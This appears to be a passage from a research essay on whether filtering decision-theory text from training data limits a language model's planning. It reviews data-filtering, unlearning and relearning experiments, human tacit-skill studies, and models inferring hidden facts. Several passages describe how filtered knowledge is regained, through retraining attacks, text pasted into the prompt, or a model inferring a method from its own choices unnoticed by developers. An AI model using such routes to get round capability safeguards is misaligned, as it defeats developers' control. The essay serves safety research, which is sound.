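A filtered model might also be weaker in general, so the researchers compared models at the same *background loss*, the average penalty for predictions that were not thinned. A background loss of 2.8 means the model typically gave the correct move a probability of 6 per cent, and a loss of 1.85 means about 16 per cent. Models trained to predict only a tenth of the replies to check had to lower their background loss by a further 0.3 to 0.5 to reach the same skill as models trained to predict all of them.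 This difference hardly changed between models of 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters.

Marosi and Antal explain the delay by assuming that the skill has two sources, its own examples and the rest of the corpus. Write O(f) for the odds of a legal escape, meaning its probability divided by the probability of an unsafe move, when the model trains on a fraction f of the examples. Their assumption is

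O(f) = f · O(1) + (1 − f) · O(0).

They then define the *corpus support* t by O(0)/O(1) = t/(1 + t). It measures what the rest of the corpus contributes, in units of what the skill's own examples contribute. Dividing the first equation by O(1) gives O(f)/O(1) = (f + t)/(1 + t), so the change in the logarithm of the odds is

ln( (f + t) / (1 + t) ).

With all the examples, f is 1 and the change is zero. With a tenth of them, the change is about −1.53 if t is 0.15 and −2.18 if t is 0.015. Marosi and Antal measured roughly these two values of t, with corpus support falling from 0.15–0.16 at a background loss of 2.8 to 0.014–0.015 at a loss of 1.85.

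The table shows the formula's results for a position where a model trained on all the examples assigns a 90 per cent probability to a legal escape.

| Share of examples kept | Probability when t = 0.15 | Probability when t = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 78% | 74% |
| 10% | 66% | 50% |
| None | 54% | 12% |

The table keeps the 90 per cent fixed to isolate the effect of t, but the fully trained model also improves. Lower corpus support therefore means the filtered model has fallen further behind, not that it has forgotten anything. The formula applies to single positions, and the drop is only about 0.6 times as large when all positions are pooled.

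For the small chess models, the formula predicted the pooled drop with a typical error of 0.04, without being fitted to the thinned models. It also worked fairly well for a 7-billion-parameter model of web text that had trained on 30 per cent of its chances to name a country's capital. The typical error was 0.14, compared with 0.61 when Marosi and Antal left corpus support out of the calculation. For six other skills, including grammar, brackets and the notation for molecules, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7 unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters. Applying the formula to planning would therefore require measuring planning first.

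### Good moves without the rule

Marosi and Antal also tested a chess model whose training did not count any replies to check. The model, which had 64 million parameters, put 48 per cent of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2 per cent for a normal model. But when they considered only legal replies, the model's most probable move was the one actually played in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for the normal model and 30 per cent for random choice.

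This model had still read the replies, even though its predictions of them didn't count. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, the legal reply these models ranked highest was the one actually played in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for normal models.

The ranking test is much easier for these models because it discards the illegal moves before comparing the rest. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two moves, where one move is legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 to 78 per cent of pairs, with the largest model doing best, while normal models did so in 93 to 97 per cent. The filtered models had learned a good deal about where a king is safe, but not that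 a player must always respond to a check.

A model trained on records of planning could have a similar gap. It might choose well when a program lists the feasible delivery plans but badly when it has to work out which plans are feasible.

Most of the corpus support seems to come from closely related material. When Marosi and Antal also removed practice on positions where an otherwise normal move would expose the king, corpus support fell by 63 per cent. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33 or 19 per cent, close to the share of positions removed.

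Practice at answering one kind of check did not help a model answer another. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because a knight jumps over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 per cent for new knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent in positions where every legal reply is a block. Training on blocks instead raised the probability in those positions to 89 per cent. Each version was trained only once, and there were only 92 test positions for blocks, but the difference is large.

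A textbook would cover both cases with one rule, that any reply must leave the king safe from attack. The model practised one kind of reply without learning that rule.

### Putting the examples back

The delay matters less if the model can catch up quickly. Marosi and Antal restored the missing examples at various points in training and measured how much text a model then needed to reach a set level. They divided this by the amount a new model of the same size needs to reach that level from scratch.

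| What they had withheld | Models | What the models had to regain | Training needed, compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | Chess, 9.7 to 431 million parameters | A set level of skill | At most 0.1–0.8% |
| Capitals of countries | Web text, 7 billion | A set level of skill | 1.1% and 1.8% |
| 97% of text about the programming language Rust | Web text, 7 billion | Half the lost accuracy | 2.1% |
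| All text on astronomy, on Rust or in Chinese | Web text, 20 to 300 million | Half the lost accuracy | 1.9–7.5% in 11 of 12 cases |

The chess and capitals figures come from the most advanced checkpoints. The chess figures also leave out 50 preparatory steps that restart the training process, and including them brings the figures to 3.1 to 7.5 per cent. The figure for the large Rust model leaves out some Rust it was trained on before the rest was restored. If that text is included, the model needed 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy.

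A well-trained network might learn any new rule quickly, so Marosi and Antal built a control by relabelling the legal replies to check under a fixed scheme, which produced a false rule of equal difficulty. New models learned the true and false rules at the same speed, to within 6 per cent. But models already trained on chess data without replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the false rule as the true one, so that data had prepared them for the true rule in particular.

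Catching up took less training as the models improved at everything else. To predict how much training is needed, Marosi and Antal take a normally trained model with the same background loss and measure how far its skill exceeds the target level. They measure this lead in log odds, where each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With no lead, a filtered model needed roughly a quarter to two fifths of the training required to start again. Each unit of lead reduced the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules.

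The filtered model's score was nearly useless for predicting how much training would restore the skill. Among models that still scored close to the bottom, ranking pairs by current score gave the correct order of training needed only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Ranking them by the normal model's lead was correct 85 per cent of the time. A developer who filtered out decision theory and found that the model planned badly would therefore know little about how much training it would need to plan well.

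Removing a skill after a model has learned it gives weaker protection than withholding the training data from the start. Among chess models that started from the same measured level, those that had never practised replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn them as those that had learned the skill and then lost it. Small models trained on 3 per cent of the examples later needed only a quarter as much training to learn the skill as models trained on none.

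### Medicine, biology and text supplied by the user

Other researchers have filtered whole subjects out of training data, usually to test defences against misuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier marked each token as medical or not. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and training ignored the model's predictions for those tokens.

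The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance, while their scores outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

Filtering by token works better than filtering whole documents because useful passages often appear in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English pages. Decision theory also appears in documents on other subjects, such as an economics essay with two paragraphs that work backwards from a deadline.

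They also tested the effect of labeling errors by flipping some labels at random. Even a low error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate in larger models, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would remove any text that makes a model better at medicine. In their experiments, these two kinds of text overlapped enough for the filter to work. They could overlap much less for planning, because a chess game isn't about decision theory but may still improve a model's decisions.

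*Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strong version of the filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models scored at chance on questions that didn't show them the possible answers. Training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the knowledge.

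The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When researchers asked them 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, they answered well if the prompt included the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

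For decision theory, the equivalent would be to give the model a chapter on dynamic programming, either pasted in by a user or found through a search tool. The biology test was easier because the model only had to find the answer in the summary. A chapter on dynamic programming describes a method, which the model must still carry out on a new map.

*Deep Ignorance* also notes that the biology texts and tests used in its attacks cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, so an attacker might struggle to obtain good training material. Material on decision theory is easier to obtain, because any university library has textbooks on it.

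*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to handle unwanted text that the labels miss. The method leaves unwanted text in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for it. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled text can change the whole network, but if it concerns the unwanted topic, it mostly changes the reserved part, which already deals with that topic.

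In one test, researchers removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. The labels missed a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the amount the labels missed. This share fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

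In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and then retrained it on biology articles. The model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an unfiltered one. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same number, and one trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed needed only 13 million. The method used about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than normal training, and the researchers expect it to be just as vulnerable as filtering to information in the prompt.

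For planning, this method might remove what the model learns from theory that is hard to label, such as a program that implements the Bellman equation. But if delivery logs and textbooks train the same part of the network, deleting that part would also remove some of what the model learned from the logs, which the developer meant to keep. The tests with Spanish and biology don't show whether that would happen.

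### A wider gap that is easier to close

Rathi and Radford report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but that larger models need less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover what the filter removed.

These trends concern different quantities. A filter's effectiveness is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. As both models improve, the unfiltered model benefits increasingly from the examples that the filtered model lacks, so corpus support falls and the gap widens. In chess, the gap for models with no practice at answering check grew by 1.39 in log odds as background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8.

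Meanwhile, the filtered model is learning almost everything else the skill requires. A strong chess model knows how the pieces move and which squares they attack, and only has to learn that a check must be answered. So as general ability improves, the filtered model falls further behind on the withheld skill but has less left to learn to acquire it.

"Cheaper" here means that recovery takes a smaller share of the original training, though the amount of text can still grow. For example, if a model trained on 10 billion tokens recovers with 0.2 per cent of that amount and one trained on 100 billion recovers with 0.1 per cent, the first needs 20 million tokens and the second needs 100 million.

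This also helps to explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining. Marosi and Antal note that the 300 million tokens used in those attacks were only 0.055 per cent of the models' original training. After restoring the Rust text, they trained their own Rust model on up to 13 per cent of the amount of its original training. The kind of knowledge may also matter. Biology consists of many separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach you the next, whereas in chess a single rule covers every reply to check.

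Decision theory is probably somewhere in between. The Bellman equation can be written in one line, but a model also needs to recognise the many situations where it applies.

### Reinventing an algorithm after unlearning it

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can reconstruct a missing theory, which the experiments on chess and medicine don't test. The researchers trained three existing models to stop revealing a particular algorithm, a procedure called unlearning. They then gave the models programming problems that the algorithm solves, with a limit on running time that ruled out slow methods. Each unlearned model could run code, and it wrote itself feedback after each failure.

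The 20 algorithms included three for finding shortest routes. One of these was Bellman–Ford, which repeatedly lowers provisional distances, as in the delivery van example. The 20 also included the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for the two models that write out their reasoning at length.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, steps explained | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, steps explained |
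|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 22.7 | 96.1 | 34.4 | 96.1 |
| Dijkstra | 55.5 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 42.2 | 85.2 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Hungarian | 0 | 24.2 | 0 | 17.2 |

The models often found a method for shortest routes without hints, but never one for assigning jobs. A third model, which isn't trained to reason at length, solved less than 10 per cent of the problems for each of these four algorithms without hints. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the more complicated ones, no model recovered the algorithm without a hint.

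An explanation of the steps in ordinary language raised the two reasoning models' average success rate from about a third to nearly three quarters. The biology questions left open this case, where the missing material is a method that the model has to apply. A filtered model would probably also benefit from a chapter pasted into its prompt, although Zhao, Luo and colleagues' models had plenty of other training in algorithms to help them follow the explanation.

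The model's other training also makes the experiment a poor substitute for filtering the training data. The unlearning targeted one algorithm at a time, so a model that had lost Dijkstra's algorithm could still know Bellman–Ford and the general idea of dynamic programming. Unlearning also tends to leave part of a skill in place, as Marosi and Antal found in chess. Zhao, Luo and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what a model could reinvent.

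Some of the failures after unlearning may instead come from disrupted recall, which a model trained without the algorithm would not have to overcome. Merely stopping the original models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, lowered their success rate by 19 to 39 per cent.

### Filtering theory and filtering traces

Explanations of decision theory are much easier to filter out than records of planning, because they use a distinctive vocabulary and probably make up a tiny part of ordinary text. Suppose they account for 0.1 per cent of a corpus. Even if a filter removed ten documents by mistake for each correct one, the developer would lose only about 1 per cent of the data. If records of people pursuing goals account for 20 per cent, even a perfect filter would remove a fifth of the corpus. The company with the protein designer can therefore remove the theory, but it would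 lose too much data if it removed the records.

The benefit of filtering decision theory out of the training data is uncertain. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as producing insulting text. The Bellman equation is precise knowledge of this kind, but the habit of thinking beyond the next step is much more like a general tendency, since a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

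Removing the theory could still plausibly delay or narrow a model's competence. Marosi and Antal found that a lack of direct examples delayed every skill they tested, and that the chess models' shortfall grew as they improved. Their models also failed to infer a simple rule that would have covered both knight checks and blocks. A theory states such rules. Without it, a model might learn to route vans and schedule nurses as two unrelated skills, and have nothing to apply to a third problem. That narrowness would benefit a developer worried about transfer.

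Marosi and Antal's experiments withheld practice at the skill itself. A filter for decision theory keeps nearly all the practice at planning, along with the closely related material that accounted for most of the corpus support in chess. If explanations of theory made up 1 per cent of the examples that teach planning, the filter would leave f at 0.99. With t at 0.015, the log odds would change by only about −0.01, too little for any planning test to detect.

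In that calculation, a page of theory is worth no more than any other example of the same length, which is the point the two sides dispute. Removing a page on dynamic programming matters a great deal if the page teaches a model as much as a thousand delivery logs, but very little if the model needs the logs to make any sense of the page or learns the same lesson from them anyway. None of these experiments measures how much a model learns from an explanation compared with a demonstration, because each removes either all the text on a subject or only the practice.

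The relearning results also weaken the case for the filter as a lasting safeguard. A model that has read many records of planning may need little further training to learn the theory, and it might need none if a user supplies the theory in the prompt. A developer who later trains the model on an operations manual could teach it the theory by accident.

An experimenter could measure this by adapting Marosi and Antal's control. The experimenter would train one model with the records of planning and one without, leaving the theory out of both, and then give each a short course in dynamic programming. Other copies of each model would get an equally long course that consistently teaches a false rule, such as always choosing the cheapest last road. If the records had prepared a model for the true theory, the model trained on them would learn the true course much faster than the false one, and this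 advantage would be smaller in the model trained without them.

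## Doing without telling, in people and in models

A model that learns to route vans from delivery logs may be unable to explain how. This matters to the company with the filter because it removed explanations of the method from the training data. People also struggle to explain their skills, and philosophers and psychologists were studying this long before language models existed.

### Ryle and his critics

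Gilbert Ryle used the term "intellectualist legend" for the assumption that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then following it. On this view, an intelligent person must first "do a bit of theory" and then "do a bit of practice" (quoted in Kremer, 2017, *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*).

Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, objected that considering a rule is not enough, because someone still has to apply it. Suppose a dispatcher follows the rule "take the route with the lowest total". She has to decide whether to include tolls in the total and whether this morning's fog makes yesterday's travel times useless. If deciding well means consulting another rule, she will need a further rule to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point she must apply a rule well without consulting another. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes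 the same point with an instruction manual, which only helps a reader who already knows how to use a screwdriver.

Ryle concluded that knowing how comes before knowing that. The Philosophers' Magazine explains this with recipes, which describe what people who can already cook do. On this view, a textbook on decision theory describes a practice that existed before the book, and the other records still contain that practice if the book is deleted. But Ryle's argument is about what skill consists of, so it doesn't show that a particular learner can acquire a skill from records alone, and many people do learn to cook from recipes.

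In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, the dispatcher knows that a particular way of choosing roads is a way to route vans, and she grasps this fact in a practical form that lets her act on it. Their defenders answer the regress by pointing out that people can use a fact without considering it first. A driver who knows that a bridge closes at six will turn off early without reciting the closing time.

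Most philosophers now seem to accept an answer of this kind, according to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016). Stanley later argued that automatic mechanisms apply the knowledge and so end the regress, but *Problems with Intellectualism* disputes whether this can explain skilled action. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that a hidden mechanism must still apply the rule correctly, and that calling it automatic doesn't explain why it succeeds.

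*Stanley and Williamson*, a set of course notes on the debate, explains what their reply means for tacit skill. If practical knowledge is knowledge of a fact, we can't assume that nobody can put it into words just because it is practical. But the dispatcher might know the fact only as "this is how to do it", while pointing at what she does. Neither side's theory predicts how much of a skill a learner can explain in general terms, so that has to be measured.

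### A simulated sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people controlled simulated systems with how well they answered questions about them. In one task, the player ran a sugar factory and chose how many workers to employ each turn. Write W for the workforce in hundreds and P for the output in thousands of tons. The output on turn t was

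P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t − 1).

Both numbers ran from 1 to 12, and the program replaced any result outside that range with the nearest limit. It usually also moved the output one step up or down at random on two-thirds of turns. The players did not see the equation.

Suppose the target is 9,000 tons, the factory has just produced 6,000, and we ignore the random steps.

| Turn | Workers hired | Calculation | Output |
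|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2 × 8 − 6 | 10,000 tons |
| 2 | 800 | 2 × 8 − 10 | 6,000 tons |
| 3 | 700 | 2 × 7 − 6 | 8,000 tons |

The same 800 workers produce 10,000 tons on one turn and 6,000 on the next, which would puzzle anyone who expects output to depend only on the workforce. A good policy is to set W halfway between the last output and the target. If the last output was 5 and the target is 9, W is 7, which gives 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. Setting W to 9 then keeps the output at 9.

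Afterwards, players answered written questions. In a typical one, the factory had 600 workers, had just produced 6,000 tons and would now employ 900 workers, and players had to work out the next output. The answer is 12,000 tons (2 × 9 − 6), and the old workforce does not affect it.

Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Talking through the task while doing it had no effect on either by itself, but combined with instruction it improved control.

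Instruction alone didn't help, possibly because the equation gives the output of a known workforce, while the manager has to work backwards each turn from a wanted output to the workforce that would produce it. Talking through each turn may have made people carry out this extra step.

### What the questions may have missed

Some psychologists took these results as evidence that people have two separate learning systems, one conscious and one unconscious. Shanks and St. John (1994) argued in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* that this conclusion is justified only if the test of what people can report covers the knowledge they actually use and is sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that they consciously know.

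An older series of experiments shows how researchers can test for the wrong knowledge. In the 1950s, researchers had people say any words they liked and murmured approval after every plural noun. People began to produce more plurals but couldn't say what earned the approval. In 1961 Dulany showed that they had been following a different rule, staying with the same kind of thing. Someone who won approval for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also plural. They knew their own rule, but the experimenters had asked about another one. A van driver who always takes the cheaper last road would also fail a question about lowest totals but might describe her own rule perfectly.

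Shanks and St. John suggested that the players in Berry and Broadbent's experiments had learned many separate responses, such as "at 5,000 tons, hire 700 workers". These would be enough to control the system well but would help little in answering questions about how it works. The players might have been able to report these responses if anyone had asked.

For a more sensitive test, they suggested having each player instruct a partner, whose performance would show how much of the skill the player had put into words. Mathews and colleagues had already used this method with strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The instructors did better than their partners, so the instructions had not conveyed everything the instructors knew.

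Shanks and St. John knew of only one study that had come close to showing two systems in another way. In that study, Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule of a simulated system while people also did a distracting task. The change hurt performance more among people whose version was easy to describe than among those whose version was hard to describe. Without the distracting task, the pattern was reversed. Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found neither difference.

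Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly, although most of the individual correlations were too weak to be significant. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers an explanation that needs only one learning system. The factory has 144 combinations of previous output and new workforce, and the questions cover the whole range. Good managers stay near the target and see far fewer of these combinations than bad managers do, so they would learn the answers to fewer questions.

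They tested this with 38 students, who each played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who had seen more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56 per cent of questions about combinations they had seen and 39 per cent of the others.

Control and question scores were almost unrelated across the whole group. A statistical analysis divided the students into 28 with middling results and 10 who had done either well or badly at both tasks. Among the 28, the correlation between control and answers was −0.73, but the analysis had formed the groups from these same scores, so that figure partly reflects the division. The analysis did not use the number of combinations seen to form the groups, and students who had seen more combinations still tended to have worse control (−0.67) and better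 answers (0.64).

In a second experiment with 81 students, those whose target changed between blocks saw more combinations than those with a fixed target, as Buchner and colleagues had predicted, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Wide experience evidently isn't enough if the learner doesn't remember it.

The same explanation may apply to a model trained on an expert's records, which mostly cover good situations. Questions about the rest of the system may expose gaps that the model's performance doesn't. Reber (2013) argues that the dispute about people has persisted because it is hard to prove that awareness is absent. A developer who asks a model for its method and gets a poor answer faces the same difficulty.

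### Models that state a rule nobody told them

Deleting a dangerous fact from the training data can leave indirect evidence of it scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can combine such evidence and state the fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each revealed very little about an underlying fact, then asked the models about that fact. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the training examples.

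In one task, the examples gave distances between familiar cities and "City 50337", a label for Paris. No example named Paris, and every familiar city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour. Ten versions of GPT-3.5 each learned about five hidden cities from roughly 5,000 examples per city. When asked which city a label stood for, they named the right one 56 per cent of the time. They could also answer questions about the hidden city, for example by distinguishing a typical local food from the foods of neighbouring countries.

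Another task is closer to learning a rule from a record of behaviour. GPT-3.5 was trained on short Python programs that applied a function with a meaningless name to a number and showed the result. If the function turned 19 into 6, the hidden rule might be "divide by 3 and round down". There were 19 functions, and the training data never included a definition or a request for one. After training, GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions and often work backwards from a result to the original number.

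| Hidden information | Training examples | What GPT-3.5 could state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of a city | Distances to other cities | The right city 56% of the time |
| A function | Single inputs and outputs | Most simple definitions, fewer of the complicated ones |
| Which two of five functions are in use | Outputs with no function named | The right pair more often than the baseline, but still rarely |
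| How often a coin lands heads | Single flips | Little with accuracy, but its answers usually differed between 70% and 80% coins |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of them are odd or even | The right value with an average probability of 80% |

A model might give a common definition such as x + 14 whatever it had trained on. To account for this, Treutlein and colleagues asked the same model about its other functions and measured how often it gave that definition for them. A model choosing at random among the 19 definitions would be right 1 time in 19. The trained models beat the baselines in every task, though sometimes only slightly. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, the margin was 6 per cent, even after they had practised combining other functions.

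GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it trained on them. It had therefore probably learned the rule during training, rather than recalling training examples and working out the rule when questioned.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on. On three of these, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples like those in its training data, so its advantage came from inferring and using the hidden information. But the two models may differ in many ways besides size, and both are now several generations old. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden information in cases that matter for safety, because it would be much more complex. That judgement needs to be tested again on newer models.

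The training sets also contained only evidence about the hidden information. In an ordinary corpus, the evidence is mixed with a lot of irrelevant text, which should make the inference harder, though the evidence also comes in more varied forms, which might help.

GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and division, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar idea. After the filter, a model may lack the concept of dynamic programming and have to build a description from ordinary ideas such as adding, comparing and choosing the lowest. The tested models could define functions with unusual numbers, such as x + 883, which shows some ability to assemble a rule from familiar parts. But they did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, and the Bellman equation is considerably harder because it defines the value of each place in terms of the values of other places.

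### Tendencies, rules and methods

A model can describe its own behaviour without explaining how to plan. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that models fine-tuned on choices can describe tendencies they acquired from them, such as a willingness to take risks. Similarly, a model trained on the logs of a dispatcher who avoids any road that might close might say "I avoid risks". That would be a form of self-knowledge, but another dispatcher couldn't use it to find the cheapest route on an unfamiliar map.

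In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and they adjusted their predictions after the researchers changed that behaviour. They therefore seem to have information about themselves that isn't in the data. This doesn't show that they can explain their choices, since a dispatcher may foresee that she would send the van through B without being able to say why B is best.

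Treutlein and colleagues' models went further when they wrote down a function, because a definition covers inputs that were not in the training examples. But such a function is like the sugar factory equation, which describes how the factory responds but not what its manager should do.

Without the random steps, a factory output of 6 can only lead to even outputs, unless the result falls below the minimum of 1. A manager who must produce exactly 9,000 tons therefore has to start by cutting production. Hiring 300 workers gives 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, which the program raises to 1, and hiring 500 on the next turn gives 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Someone could recite the equation and never find this plan, because its first step moves output away from the target. To find it, the manager needs a way to compare sequences of decisions by their final outputs.

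| What the model states | In the sugar factory | What it lets someone else do |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency | "I change the workforce cautiously" | Guess what this manager will do |
| A rule of the system | "Output is twice the workforce minus the last output" | Predict the result of each choice |
| A general method | "Work back from the target and compare what each choice leads to" | Find a plan here and in other systems |

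None of these experiments on models belongs in the last row. General language models can describe dynamic programming, but they have almost certainly read about it, so their descriptions don't show that they worked it out from records of planning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues' unlearned models reinvented methods for finding the shortest route, but they weren't describing a skill they had learned from examples.

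A correct description can also have little to do with how the model makes its choices. A model may give a textbook explanation while following a crude rule, or play well but explain its play badly, as the chess model QUEEN does. Similarly, the maze networks wrote invalid search logs and then found the right path. An examiner would need to check that the stated method predicts the model's choices, including its mistakes.

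### Recovering the theory from the skill

Tacit skill may work only on problems that resemble the records. A method stated in words can be useful on a wider range of problems, because the model can write it out and apply it step by step to a new kind of problem, or turn it into a program that works on maps of any size. The model can also pass the method to another model that never saw the records. A filtered model that could state its method would have recovered part of the removed theory in a form that makes transfer more likely.

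In the unlearning experiments, the two reasoning models did far better with an explanation of the missing algorithm, so a model that could write such an explanation for itself might gain as much. But in Berry and Broadbent's experiments, people who received an explanation controlled the system no better unless they also talked through the task. Models that reason in writing do something similar, though the comparison with people is loose.

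A developer might not notice that a model had recovered what was left out of its training data. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, no training document contained the hidden fact, so a search of the data would not have found it. The models could also use what they had learned without writing it down.

A model could work out what method it uses by studying its own choices. Shanks and St. John mention that people may do this, noticing how they respond and then inferring what they must have learned. A filtered model could plan routes on a hundred small maps, list the results and look for a rule that explains them. GPT-3.5 was poor at finding rules from examples in its prompt, but it wasn't allowed to reason in writing. GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests. So a model that can't state its method when first asked might be able to after studying its choices.

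Shanks and St. John's partner test would suit this question well. An experimenter would train a model on routes but not on decision theory, then test it on maps with altered costs to find out which rule it follows. The model would then write instructions, in ordinary language, for a partner model that follows instructions well but plans badly. If the partner improved on larger maps and in new domains, the instructions would contain something general about planning.

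The partner might also improve just because the instructions told it to be careful. For comparison, it should receive instructions from a second model trained on the same maps with the routes shuffled. It should also receive an explanation written by a person who knows the theory. If that explanation doesn't help either, the partner can't follow a method of this kind, and its failure isn't evidence of what the first model could or couldn't put into words.
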